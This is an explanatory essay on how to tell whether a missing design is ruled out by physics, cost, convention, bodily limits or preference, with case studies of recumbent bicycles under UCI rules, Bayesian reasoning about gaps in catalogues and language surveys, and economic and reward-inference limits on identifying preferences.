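# What a missing design reveals: telling physical impossibility, cost, convention and human preference apart

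## What is an absent design, and what can account for it?

A design is a description of something a person could try to make, such as a bicycle, a drug molecule or a bomb shelter. An absent design is one that nobody has made, and most of the designs people could describe are absent. Some would break the laws of physics, cost too much, go against a rule or habit, or not suit the human body. Others are unwanted, or nobody has thought to try them. These absences all look the same to an observer who sees only the things that exist. It matters whether the observer could still work out the reasons, because a design that physics rules out would be missing whoever did the building, but the observer could learn something about the people if their taste was the reason.

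### Design spaces and Zwicky's grid

A *design space* is the set of all designs that a chosen list of features can describe, whether or not anyone has built them. An *absent design* is a point or region of a design space with no example in the available data. Biologists use the same idea for body shapes, including shapes that never evolved.

Both definitions depend on prior choices. Suppose a cataloguer describes bicycles by wheel size, frame material and number of gears. A recumbent, on which the rider leans back with the feet in front, then has no separate place in the space, so it cannot be missing from it. If the cataloguer adds the rider's posture, the space gains many new combinations, many of them empty.

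The choice of records matters as much. The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), which governs world cycle racing, includes no recumbents in its list of hour records (the distance a rider covers on a track in one hour). A streamlined recumbent holds the hour record in the International Human-Powered Vehicle Association's table, which covers machines of any shape (IHPVA, 2019). Records also contain mistakes. The IHPVA table lists Marcel Berthet's ride of 49.99 km under 1932, on a "Std bicycle". According to *velo velocars*, a history of the recumbents made by the French builder Charles Mochet, Berthet rode that distance in September 1933 on a machine fully enclosed in a streamlined shell. Anyone who relied on the table would miss this early streamliner.

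The astronomer Fritz Zwicky turned the idea of a design space into a working method. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes its modern form. A group lists the features of a problem as column headings, writes the possible values under each, and takes one value from every column to get a configuration. The number of configurations is the product of the column lengths. Ritchey's main example models how well Swedish rescue services could handle accidents with hazardous materials. Its five columns have 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4 values, which gives 768 configurations.

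A grid soon has too many configurations to judge one by one. Nine columns of four values give 262,144 configurations but only 576 pairs of values, so the group judges the pairs instead. When it rules out a pair, it also rules out every configuration containing that pair. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, puts the typical reduction at 90% or even 99%. However, checking pairs can miss conflicts among three or more values. Cyclists say a part can be any two of strong, light and cheap, but not all three. Each pair is possible, so a check of pairs would not rule out a part with all three.

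Ritchey gives three grounds for ruling out a pair. The first is logical contradiction. A shelter programme cannot build only in the largest cities and also give everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. The second is empirical, since nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. The third is normative, meaning that people think the pair unwise or wrong. Fire chiefs told Ritchey's group that they could supply specialised equipment to nearly every rescue service, but that doing so without training was bad policy. In a study for an education ministry, the question was for what purposes, if any, a school may assess its pupils' moral values.

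Ritchey warns that modellers must use normative grounds with care and have them "clearly designated as such". Otherwise an ideological objection can pass for a finding about the world, or a doubtful technical argument can hide an ethical one. He also wants the group to write down its reasons immediately, because people soon forget them. Zwicky, working by hand, marked each pair only as possible or not, without recording the type of grounds for ruling it out. An observer of existing things has even less to go on, because they see only which cells of the grid are blank and have nobody to ask why.

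### The candidate causes

Ritchey's empirical ground is too broad here because it groups laws of nature, the current state of technology and limited resources together. The causes below are narrower.

| Cause | Definition | Nearest of Ritchey's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical impossibility | No maker could produce a working example, whatever they spent | Empirical |
| Cost | The resources that making or using the design takes, given the technology and prices of the time | Empirical, though he suggests a separate flag for options that are possible but unrealistically expensive |
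| Convention | A habit, standard or rule that makers follow because others do or because someone enforces it | Normative |
| Bodily limit | A fact about human size, strength, senses or health that makes the design unusable by people | Empirical |
| Preference | What people would choose among options that are open to them at equal cost | Normative |
| Never tried or recorded | Nobody has attempted the design, or somebody has and the data at hand leave it out | None |

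These explanations do not include logical contradiction. The description of a tandem for one rider contradicts itself, so no change in the world could produce one. Chance also complicates the explanation, because a small collection can miss a rare design.

### A counterfactual test

A cause explains a gap if removing that cause alone would let the design appear. "Appear" needs a definite meaning, such as at least one example in the same kind of data within ten years. The test for a rule is to imagine its repeal, and the test for cost is to imagine that somebody pays the difference. Nobody can remove a law of nature, so the test for physical impossibility is to imagine removing all the other causes instead. Physical impossibility explains the gap if the design still would not appear with every rule lifted, any sum paid and willing users found.

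The test gives odd answers when two causes are each enough to keep a design out. Suppose a federation bans a machine that also throws its rider at every corner. Neither lifting the ban nor fixing the steering would bring entries on its own, so the test identifies no cause even though there are two. The solution is to look for the smallest set of causes whose joint removal would make the design appear. The opposite problem arises when a machine costs 900 francs to make and buyers will pay only 800. Either a cheaper process or buyers willing to pay more would bring the machine to market, so the test identifies both cost and preference as causes. It seems a mistake to ask which of them is the real one.

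Cost also changes with time, which is why its definition refers to the technology and prices of the day. Hadland and Lessing, in *A Complete Illustrated History of the Recumbent Bicycle*, think that the greatest handicap of recumbents has been the lack of a mass-produced front-wheel hub with built-in gears and cranks. A French company now makes such a hub in short runs, at a price that would easily double the cost of a recumbent. The obstacle that looked like missing technology is now cost. Short runs raise the price, and they are presumably short because few people ride recumbents, so the price partly reflects habit and taste.

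Preferences also affect cost through wages. Suppose a streamlined bicycle shell takes 60 hours of sanding resin, and workers will do this only for 5 euros an hour more than they would accept for pleasanter work of equal skill. Their dislike of sanding then adds 300 euros to the shell's cost. If the shell is 300 euros too expensive to sell, both cost and preference explain its absence, because the preference raised the cost. But an observer would be wrong to treat this preference about jobs as a preference about bicycles.

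Bodily limits act through mechanics in much the same way. Matt Weaver, who built and raced a streamlined bicycle as an engineering student, explained his design in IHPVA's *Human Power* (1994). He estimated that the ideal shape, a narrow teardrop around a rider lying flat, could average 90 mph on half a horsepower, which many cyclists can keep up for an hour. The IHPVA record for distance ridden in an hour is about 56 miles. A real rider needs room to turn the cranks, a view of the road and cooling air, and each of these spoils the teardrop. A half-horsepower motor would fit where the rider does not, so by the test the absence of a 90 mph bicycle is due to a bodily limit, though an observer who measured only air drag would attribute it to physics alone.

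Weaver also ruled out a head-first position as too unsafe. Hadland and Lessing record that another builder, Gardner Martin, had put his rider in a prone position in 1975. Riders were equally vulnerable to head injury in both cases, but the builders differed in the risk they would accept, so Weaver's exclusion was at least partly a matter of preference. Ritchey's list of flags includes one for options that are possible but too risky for the people involved.

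### The recumbent bicycle

With recumbents there are really two gaps to explain. They are absent from races under UCI rules, and they are scarce on ordinary roads.

Some causes can be ruled out for both. Hadland and Lessing trace geared recumbents to the 1890s, so the design is possible and people have tried it. The human body doesn't prevent it either. In the 1920s, a German physician named Gmelin found that riders' heart rates were 10 to 12 beats a minute lower when riding uphill on a recumbent than on an ordinary bicycle, although the recumbent was about 13 pounds heavier.

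The order of events helps explain why recumbents are missing from racing. In the autumn of 1932 Mochet asked whether his new recumbent, the Vélo-Vélocar, complied with the UCI's regulations, and was told that it did. On 7 July 1933 Francis Faure, a second-rate rider, rode one 45.055 km in an hour without a fairing, beating a record that had stood since 1914 by about 0.8 km. In February 1934 the UCI set up a committee to define the bicycle, and the committee published its definition on 1 April. According to Hadland and Lessing, the crank axle could be no more than 10 cm ahead of the nose of the saddle. Cycling Weekly's *Bending the (UCI) rules* gives 12 cm, but either limit excludes a recumbent. The UCI then moved Faure's ride into a special category, which the University of Houston's *Bike Variations* in effect calls "forgotten".

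Faure's record is evidence against both physical impossibility and bodily limits, and also makes it hard to argue that racers stayed away because the machine was slow. The 1934 definition is evidence for convention, because recumbents raced until it excluded them from UCI competition. Repealing it would very probably have brought them back. The rule still has successors in UCI (2026), which requires a bicycle to let the rider adopt a prescribed position, with the saddle set back.

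It is less clear why the UCI made the rule. According to Cycling Weekly, the federation did not want its most prestigious races won on machines that were in shops but that the public had shown little interest in buying. If so, the convention grew out of buyers' preferences. Critics mentioned by the University of Houston pointed instead to the makers of conventional bicycles, who gave the UCI heavy support. Neither account quotes the committee, and both could be true.

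In *Riding the First Recumbent*, Heine argues that the 1934 rule does not also explain the second gap. French touring cyclists of the 1930s did not care about the UCI's rules, and the long-distance event Paris-Brest-Paris admitted recumbents. Yet by the end of the decade, almost half of the "for sale" advertisements in magazines like *Le Cycliste* were for recumbents. Heine tried a Mochet recumbent from the period, kept falling over, and blamed the indirect steering. He concludes that the machines did not work well enough.

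The advertisements are decent evidence that owners were giving up. The test ride is much weaker evidence, since Heine was tired, too tall for the machine, and had to splay his legs to clear the handlebars. Other riders did better. Henri Martin, riding a Vélo-Vélocar that weighed nearly 45 pounds, outperformed many riders of conventional bicycles in a 1934 endurance event in the Pyrenees. Heine's argument also doesn't fully rule out the UCI's ban as a cause, because a maker shut out of racing had less reason to spend money on better steering. The ban and the handling may well each have been a sufficient cause, since tourers would have disliked the handling even without the ban, which would have kept even a better-handling machine out of the races that sold bicycles.

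Mochet's prices are weak evidence about whether cost was the obstacle. In 1935 he brought out a simpler model, the Vélorizontal, at 595 francs, 30% less than the cheapest Vélo-Vélocar at 850. The lower price did not create a mass market, and Hadland and Lessing put total production of Vélo-Vélocars from 1932 to 1940 at about 400. But the standard Vélorizontal had no gears, so buyers were not getting the same machine for less. In East Germany in the 1950s, Paul Rinkowski proposed mass production of his recumbent, but officials refused because they did not think the public would accept it. Buyers there never had the chance to choose, so the recumbent's absence from shops is evidence only of what officials believed about public preference.

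The closest thing to removing the rule came in the 1970s. Wilson, Forrestall and Henden (1984), in *Evolution of Recumbent Bicycles and the Design of the Avatar Bluebell*, credit the revival of recumbents to a new class of racing for human-powered vehicles, set up in 1974. Eight recumbents entered the IHPVA's first championship in 1975, and dozens more raced over the next five years. This evidence is imperfect, because a recumbent had already won a design competition in 1968 and an enthusiast in California had built another in 1972. Still, the change was as fast as one would expect if a rule had been holding builders back.

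Under the new rules the machines became very fast. Sam Whittingham rode 90.60 km in an hour in 2009, while the UCI record, which Filippo Ganna set in 2022, is 56.792 km. That gap reflects all the differences between the two sets of rules, including those on fairings, so Faure's unfaired ride remains better evidence about posture alone. OzHPV's *New 24-Hour Velomobile World Record* (2026) reports that Aidan Lampe rode 1,512.775 km in a day on a faired recumbent tricycle. The sport is still small, and *WHPSC 2026* (jnyyz, 2026) reports relatively few entries at the September 2026 speed trials in Battle Mountain, Nevada. These records confirm that the design works and that a few people want it badly, but they do little to explain why most cyclists do not buy one.

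Hadland and Lessing suggest that few people buy recumbents because of habit, the costly hub and a widespread belief that drivers cannot see a low rider. Advocates of recumbents dispute that belief, but it can deter buyers even if it is mistaken. The Netherlands had an estimated 50,000 recumbents by 2006. Air drag and the UCI's rules are the same there as elsewhere, but the country is flat and windy and has many cycle paths, where riders have less to fear from drivers.

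## When is the absence of a design evidence of anything?

Anyone who asks why recumbents are missing from UCI races already knows that people have built and raced them. An observer with only a catalogue of existing things knows much less. A design's absence from the catalogue may need no explanation, since a large design space would be mostly empty even if nothing prevented makers from building any of the designs in it. The observer therefore has to work out how surprising the absence is before looking for a cause.

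### How far a gap should change an observer's mind

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works out when a failure to find evidence of something counts against it. One of his examples is a cabin in the snow. Bear tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has, so someone who looks for tracks and finds none should think a visit less likely than before. The inference fails if the person never looks outside, or if a friend covers up any tracks, because the person would then see no tracks whether or not a bear had come.

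The same reasoning applies to designs. Under one hypothesis, something blocks the design, so no example can appear. Under the other, nothing blocks it, and each new design has a chance p of being an example. If the catalogue holds n designs and each is an independent draw, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives:

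odds that something blocks the design, given the gap = odds beforehand ÷ (1 − p)^n

A design's absence changes the odds much only if (1 − p)^n is small, meaning the observer had good reason to expect an example.

Suppose one bicycle in 20 has a certain unusual frame and one in 50 has a certain unusual drive. If makers combined the two freely, about one bicycle in 1,000 would have both (p = 0.001), and the chance that a catalogue of 5,000 independently designed bicycles would contain no such bicycle is only 0.7%. If the catalogue contains none, an observer who started at even odds should be 99.3% confident that something blocks the combination.

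But makers copy one another. Mochet's 400 or so Vélo-Vélocars came from one decision to lay the rider back, so they shouldn't count as 400 draws. Suppose the 5,000 bicycles descend from 50 independent origins, and every descendant keeps its ancestor's frame and drive. The catalogue is then equivalent to 50 draws, which would all miss the combination 95% of the time. The observer's confidence rises only from 50% to 51%.

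| What the catalogue holds | Chance that every draw misses | Confidence that something blocks the design, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 independent designs, p = 0.001 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 60% |
| 5,000 designs from 50 origins, p = 0.001 | 95% | 51% | 1.1% |
| 5,000 independent designs, p = 0.0001 | 61% | 62% | 1.6% |

Real catalogues probably fall somewhere between the first two rows, because copyists do change things. The hardest number to find is p. The estimate of one in 1,000 would be too high if the frame and the drive were popular in different decades, since few makers would then have had a chance to combine them. The starting odds matter too, and even odds are generous for a combination the observer picked at random.

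The observer is 99.3% confident that something blocks the design, but can't tell from its absence what does. A law of nature, a ban and universal dislike would each reduce the chance of an example to zero.

### Cells that must be empty and cells that happen to be

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of empty cell in a table of counts. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon (2007) define a fixed zero, also called a structural zero, as a cell whose probability is zero. A sampling zero is a cell with a positive probability but no observations. In an example from another set of Carnegie Mellon notes, the row for baseball players who have hit a home run is likely to be empty on the first day of the season, but every cell should fill over the whole season.

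The documentation for the statistical software SAS gives an example of structural zeros from observations of six squirrel monkeys. The table counts displays by which monkey took the active role and which took the passive role. No monkey can take both roles in the same interaction, so the cells that pair a monkey with itself must be empty. The analyst knows this from what the rows and columns mean, and has to mark those cells for the software because impossible pairings and pairings that merely weren't observed both have a count of zero.

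An observer can tell that a design is impossible if it is a contradiction, such as a tandem for one rider, but can rarely tell otherwise. Collecting more data helps, because designs missing by chance (sampling zeros) tend to appear eventually, while impossible ones (structural zeros) never do. But a design with a chance of one in 1,000 takes 1,000 independent draws to appear, on average, and some designs are so unlikely that no catalogue will ever be long enough to include them.

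Large grids make the problem worse. A grid with nine columns of four values has 262,144 configurations, so a catalogue of 5,000 designs must leave at least 98% of them empty. One blank configuration is therefore hardly evidence of anything. Missing pairs of values from different columns are more informative. If the four values in each column were equally common and makers combined them freely, any given pair would appear in one design out of 16. In that case, 50 designs of independent origin would all lack the pair only 4% of the time.

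However, the grid has 576 pairs, so with 50 origins about 23 pairs would be missing by chance alone. Someone who searches the whole grid for gaps and then picks a striking one to explain may well have picked one that arose by chance.

### Missing languages

Linguists have long faced this problem, because many of them want to know which kinds of grammar are impossible for people and have mostly had to rely on surveys of existing languages. Dryer (1998), in *Why Statistical Universals are Better than Absolute Universals*, describes an attempt to explain a gap that did not exist. In 1977 the linguist Pullum argued that there was no evidence of any language that normally puts the object first, and offered a possible explanation. Shortly afterwards, Derbyshire published evidence that Hixkaryana, spoken in Brazil, does so.

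Dryer concludes that no number of conforming languages gives any reason to think that exceptions are impossible. By Bayes' rule that is too strong, since each independent language that conforms slightly raises the odds that they are impossible. But he has good reason for caution, because language types become gradually rarer as one moves away from the common ones. He thinks linguists might be justified in inferring a real boundary if they found plenty of languages up to some point and none beyond it. When types become rarer gradually, those just past the rarest known ones are probably possible but even rarer. An observer of designs could likewise check how common the designs closest to a gap are.

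In *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals* (2014), Piantadosi and Gibson measured how often a sample of languages could make an existing feature value look impossible. They used the recorded frequencies of 138 features in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), a database of the world's languages, to estimate how common each value is. They then drew random samples of different sizes and counted how often an existing value failed to appear. Each failure is a false positive, because a linguist with only that sample could have declared the value impossible. The linguist Balthasar Bickel reproduces their main result in his slides *Beyond universals*.

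"Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals" estimates how many languages must be sampled to limit false positives, where a type is judged impossible only because the sample missed it. Keeping false positives down to 5% took between about 250 and nearly 1,500 languages, depending on how the true frequencies were estimated. Getting below 1% took about 500 even with the most favourable estimate. The paper suggests 500 independent languages as a rough minimum, and says linguists probably cannot find that many. Spanish and Italian do not count as two, because they are related. The World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) covers only 212 language families, and even families are not fully independent. If they were, a type that arises in 1.4% of families would still be missing from all 212 about one time in 20.

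These figures are averages over the kinds of features in WALS, so they do not rule out every inference from a gap. If a linguist had good reason to expect a type in a tenth of all languages, 29 independent languages without it would meet the 5% standard. But such expectations are hard to justify, and the surviving evidence is limited. Skirgård and colleagues (2023) report that 84% of the data in WALS are missing. In earlier slides, *Quantitative Methods in Typology*, Bickel estimates that at least 500,000 languages have existed and that linguists know roughly 500 of them.

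Experiments offer a way around the shortage of cases. *From the world to word order* (Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby, 2020) starts from the 24 possible orders of the words in a phrase like "these two blue vases". Linguists have good analyses of this order for only about 700 languages, and a few of the 24 appear in none of them. An order with a 0.1% chance of appearing in each language would be missing from 700 independent languages about half the time, so Culbertson and colleagues asked why some orders are so much more common than others, rather than trying to explain individual gaps.

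In one experiment, English speakers described pictures of shapes using only their hands, and the analysis covered the gestures of 16 people. They systematically placed the gesture for a shape's pattern closest to the gesture for the shape itself, followed by number and then location. The most common word orders follow the same arrangement. This evidence is useful because the gestures were new rather than inherited from an older system. It is not fully independent, though, because English has the same arrangement and the participants may have carried it over.

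Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, had far more data and asked about tendencies, which are easier to establish than impossibilities. They tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if a language has X, it has Y", using between 329 and 2,226 languages for each test. Each universal implies that one cell in a two-by-two table, X without Y, is empty or has unusually few languages in it. For example, if every language with a dual (a special form for exactly two things) also has a plural, the cell for languages with a dual and no plural should be empty.

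When Verkerk and colleagues treated the languages as independent, the data supported 174 of the 191 claims. When they controlled for each language's place in a global family tree and its location, the number fell to 89. Treating languages as independent when they share features through ancestry or contact is the same mistake as counting 5,000 copied bicycles as 5,000 draws. They also modelled how the features had changed along the branches of the tree. For 60 claims, or 31%, a model in which the two features influence each other's changes fitted much better than one in which they change separately. Blum (2025) reports a similar drop in support when he applies such controls to the claim that certain sounds are unusually common in basic vocabulary.

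Of the claims about hierarchies, like the one about duals and plurals, 24 out of 30 passed both corrected tests, while only 8 out of 72 claims linking word order to some other part of grammar did. The results also depend somewhat on the method. When the researchers replaced the family tree with simple family labels, 67 of the 89 claims still had support. A claim that fails may still be true, because there may have been too few independent changes to reveal a real tendency.

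Russell Gray, the senior author, recalls in the Max Planck Society's *Enduring patterns in the world's languages* (2025) that the team discussed whether to present the result as a glass half empty or half full. They chose half full because the patterns that survive have evolved repeatedly in separate families. This repetition is good evidence that something favours those patterns, but Verkerk and colleagues say their analysis cannot tell the possible causes apart.

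### Designs that never reach the record

The calculations so far have assumed that an example, once made, has a fair chance of getting into the catalogue. This may be false, as with Stephens's friend who covers up bear tracks.

People seem to reason about missing data fairly sensibly. In *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments that varied how strongly people should expect an absence. Participants judged whether something never happens or is possible but had not happened yet. Their answers fitted a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence is stronger evidence when it is less likely to have arisen by chance.

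Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people also consider how a sample was chosen. In their first experiment, 100 students imagined being scientists on an unexplored island. All saw 20 small birds with an invented property, "plaxium blood". The experimenters told some students that the expedition had only had time to sample small birds, and others that it had sampled only animals that passed a screening test for plaxium blood.

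The same sample of birds supports different conclusions depending on how it was collected. If any animal with plaxium blood could enter the sample and only small birds did, then other animals probably lack it. If the expedition sampled only small birds, the absence of other animals is no evidence either way. In all four of the paper's experiments, people extended the property to fewer other animals when the sample came from a screening test. The UCI's list of hour records is like the sample restricted to small birds, because the rules exclude recumbents however fast they are.

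Hayes and colleagues told their participants how the sample had come about, which an observer of designs often doesn't know. Incomplete records matter little if every design is equally likely to go missing, because the remaining sample is smaller but still unbiased. They can mislead when the chance of being recorded depends on the design. If cataloguers record the unusual bicycle only a tenth as often as other bicycles, the effective value of p drops from 0.001 to about 0.0001. An observer with 5,000 independent designs should then be 62% confident that something blocks it, rather than 99.3%.

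Failures are especially likely to go unrecorded. In experimental psychology, null results are less likely to be published (the "file drawer" problem), according to the Psychonomic Society's *From Null to Bayes*. A builder whose prototype falls apart may have just as little reason to publicise it. If 20 builders independently tried a design, and each had a 20% chance of success if nothing blocked it, all 20 would then fail only about 1% of the time. An observer who started at even odds and saw a full record of 20 failures would therefore become about 99% confident that something blocks the design. If the builders keep quiet, the observer cannot tell their 20 failures from a design that nobody has tried. Anyone searching chemists' published reactions for gaps faces the same difficulty.

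Unreported failures also weaken arguments in a design's favour. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that failing to find a good argument for a claim can count against it. Roughly, this holds if the person is unsure how many good arguments exist, and a larger number would make the claim more likely to be true and an argument more likely to be found. They accept that failing to find an argument against the claim can likewise support it. By the same logic, someone who counts the lack of working examples against a design should also count the lack of recorded failures in its favour, but only where builders usually report their failures.

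Secrecy can hide successes as well. In *The silence that speaks*, Yates describes how Flyorov noticed during the Second World War that major Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He inferred that the Allies were hiding work on an atomic bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to act. The gap was surprising because the journals had published such papers before. But the papers would also have stopped if the physicists had moved on to radar, so Flyorov also needed to know about the war and what fission might be used for.

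## Why can physics, cost and preference all explain the same gap?

Even after ruling out chance and poor records, an observer cannot tell from the gap alone what keeps the design from appearing. A simple model of how makers decide helps show why, and what would have to change for the observer to find out.

### Three conditions and one blank

Suppose a maker produces a design only if it is feasible, it is permitted, and its benefit to the maker is greater than its cost. The benefit is mainly what buyers will pay, so it depends on their preferences, and it is close to zero if people are physically unable to use the design. Each condition either holds or fails, which gives eight combinations, and only the one in which all three hold produces the design. Any of the other seven could explain a missing design, so its absence shows only that at least one condition fails.

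Even if the observer knows that a design is feasible and permitted, its presence or absence shows only whether b − c is positive or negative. A bicycle that costs 800 francs to make will be missing if buyers would pay only 790 francs, if they wouldn't take it for free, or if it costs 1,800 francs and they would pay 1,790. Explanations that predict the same data are *observationally equivalent*, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

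Economists face this problem when they study why a town lacks a kind of business. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, counted the firms in 202 isolated American markets, in five trades that included dentists and plumbers. In their model, the smallest market that can support one firm is the firm's fixed cost divided by the profit it makes on each customer before paying that cost. Suppose a dentist needs a town of 2,000 people. The fixed cost could be $100,000 with a profit of $50 per person, or $200,000 with a profit of $100. A town of 1,500 has no dentist in either case. Bresnahan and Reiss point out that data on profit margins and output would reveal the fixed cost, but that researchers rarely have both.

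A product can also be missing because of what firms sold in the past, even if present tastes and technology don't explain the gap. *Inference for Linear Conditional Moment Inequalities* (2019) simulates a market in which a firm offers a product only if the expected profit exceeds the fixed cost, and the fixed cost is lower for products the firm already sells. If launching a product costs 100 and keeping it on sale costs 60, a firm that expects to earn 80 from it will keep selling it but would not launch it. Two countries with the same tastes and technology could therefore have different products on sale because their firms sold different products in the past.

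### Adding chance

Makers differ from one another, and an observer cannot see everything that matters to them. A more realistic model gives each maker a probability of producing the design:

probability that the design appears = m × s(b − c)

Here m is the chance that the option is open to the maker, meaning that the design is feasible and permitted, and the maker has thought of it. Whether the maker has thought of it matters because we can learn nothing about preference from a choice if the chooser had only one option, as Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) note in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*. The function s is the logistic curve, s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when benefit and cost are equal.

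The logistic curve comes from a standard economic model of choice, set out in Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In this model, each option's value has a part that the observer can model and a part that only the chooser knows. If the hidden parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the logistic form. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive, but it makes the calculations much easier. It also means that b − c is measured relative to the spread of the hidden parts rather than in francs. The probabilities depend only on differences in value, so even an observer who knows m can recover b − c but not b or c alone.

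Now suppose that 1% of makers produce the design. Many pairs of m and b − c fit this figure, including the four below.

| Chance that the option is open (m) | Benefit minus cost (b − c) | Appearance probability now | After a subsidy worth 2 units | If the option were open to everyone, without a subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.6 | 0.010 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.10 |
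| 0.02 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| 0.011 | 2.3 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.91 |

If m = 1, every maker could produce the design but hardly any find it worthwhile. If m = 0.02, the design breaks even on average, but 98% of makers cannot produce it, are not allowed to, or have never thought of it. If m = 0.011, nearly every maker who has the option takes it. An observer who knows only the 1% figure therefore cannot tell whether the design is worth its cost, only that m is at least 0.01 and b − c is at least about −4.6. Economists call m and b − c *partially identified* because the data narrow them to a range but not to a single value.

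The differences matter to anyone who wants to change the outcome. Repealing a ban or publicising the design would do nothing if m is already 1, but if m is 0.02 and the change opened the option to everyone, half of all makers would adopt it.

### What a subsidy can reveal

A subsidy worth 2 units raises b − c by 2 and ideally leaves m unchanged. If m = 1, the appearance probability rises from 0.010 to 0.069. If m = 0.02, it rises only to 0.018, because most makers still lack the option. Among 1,000 makers deciding independently, about 69 would produce the design in the first case and 18 in the second, a difference that is easy to observe.

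But the observer has to know how much the subsidy is worth to makers, measured in units of the spread of the hidden parts of value. Knowing that it is 100 francs per bicycle may not be enough to work this out. If it were worth only 0.6 units, the probability with m = 1 would rise to 0.018, the same result that seemed to point to m = 0.02. The subsidy must also leave m unchanged, which is doubtful if announcing it brings the design to makers' attention.

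The observer also needs to know the form of s. Suppose every maker has the option, but 98% of them dislike the design so much that no ordinary subsidy would persuade them to choose it, while the other 2% follow the logistic curve with b − c = 0. The appearance probability would be 0.010 before the subsidy and 0.018 after it, just as if 98% had no option. Only a subsidy large enough to persuade the 98% would distinguish the two explanations. Economists usually assume the form. For example, *Identification and Estimation of Demand Models with Endogenous Product Entry and Exit* (2023) takes the distribution of the unobserved part of firms' fixed costs as known in order to estimate those costs from how often firms enter a market.

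The appearance probability can never exceed m. If the subsidy raises it to 0.069 without changing m, then m = 0.02 is wrong whatever the form of s. If the subsidy raises it only to 0.018, the observer must assume that s is logistic to rule out m = 1. A strong response to a subsidy is therefore better evidence that makers had the option than a weak response is that they lacked it.

A design that physics forbids is hard to tell apart from one that makers dislike. If physics forbids it, m is zero and a subsidy has no effect. If it is feasible but b − c = −20, its probability of appearing is about two in a billion, and a subsidy of 2 units raises that to about 15 in a billion. In both cases, a catalogue of realistic size would lack the design before and after the subsidy.

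An observer can predict the effect of a flat subsidy without a full breakdown of costs. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) shows that the usual data on firms entering and leaving a market cannot separate the cost of entry, the yearly fixed cost and what the firm recovers when it leaves. Suppose a maker values next year's money at 95% of this year's. Tooling that costs 100,000 francs, has no resale value and costs 10,000 a year to run is equivalent to tooling that costs 200,000, resells for 100,000 and costs 5,000 a year to run. A maker who enters and leaves a year later loses 110,000 francs in today's money either way, before counting any sales, and the two also match over longer periods.

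Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that changing one of these costs by a known amount, such as through a fixed grant to new firms, has the same predicted effect under every breakdown that fits the data. But the predicted effect of a change in the price of land or tools depends on the breakdown, because it alters several of the costs at once. Researchers often assume that one of the three costs is zero, and in Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's numerical examples, this assumption can lead them to predict the wrong direction for the effect of such a price change.

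### Goals and ways of pursuing them

The subsidy test assumes that makers are more likely to produce a design when it pays them more. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer about a person's goals without any such assumption. They describe the person with a reward function and a planner. The *reward function* represents what the person wants by giving every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1. The *planner* turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, and contains all of the person's skill, habits and biases.

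Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows a person's policy perfectly and knows what each action leads to. They let the planner be any function from reward functions to policies. They then prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is trivial, because a planner can output the same policy for every reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal. Watching the person in more situations would not help, because the policy already covers all of them.

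Preferring simple explanations does not rule out ones that seem contrived, such as a planner that ignores its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Some absurd pairs have programs barely longer than that. The first three rows below apply such pairs to makers who build only upright bicycles, and the last row is the sort of account most people would give.

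| What the makers want | How they pursue it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They build upright bicycles regardless |
| To build exactly what they do build | Perfectly |
| To avoid building exactly what they do build | They always choose the worst action for their goal |
| Profit, from bicycles that riders like | Fairly well, with some habit and limited attention |

Every account also has an opposite of almost the same length, which reverses both the goal and the planner. In the small model, the opposite account describes makers who want to lose money, so they value each design at c − b instead of b − c, but who are more likely to make a design the less they value it. Each design is then exactly as likely to appear as it is with ordinary makers. A subsidy also has the same effect, because it makes the design less attractive to these makers, so they make it more often. An observer can therefore use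 the subsidy test to distinguish a closed option from a low benefit only after ruling out such makers.

The argument also applies to makers and designs if we treat the makers as a single agent whose policy is the rule for what gets built under each set of prices, materials and laws. An observer with only a catalogue knows less than the one in the theorem, because they don't know what makers would build under other conditions and may not know which designs are feasible. Calculations or experiments might show which are feasible, but the observer would still need to separate what makers want from how they pursue it.

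The argument about simplicity is less secure than the theorem because it depends on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible account must describe human biases in great detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that nobody has found a simple method for inferring goals from behaviour.

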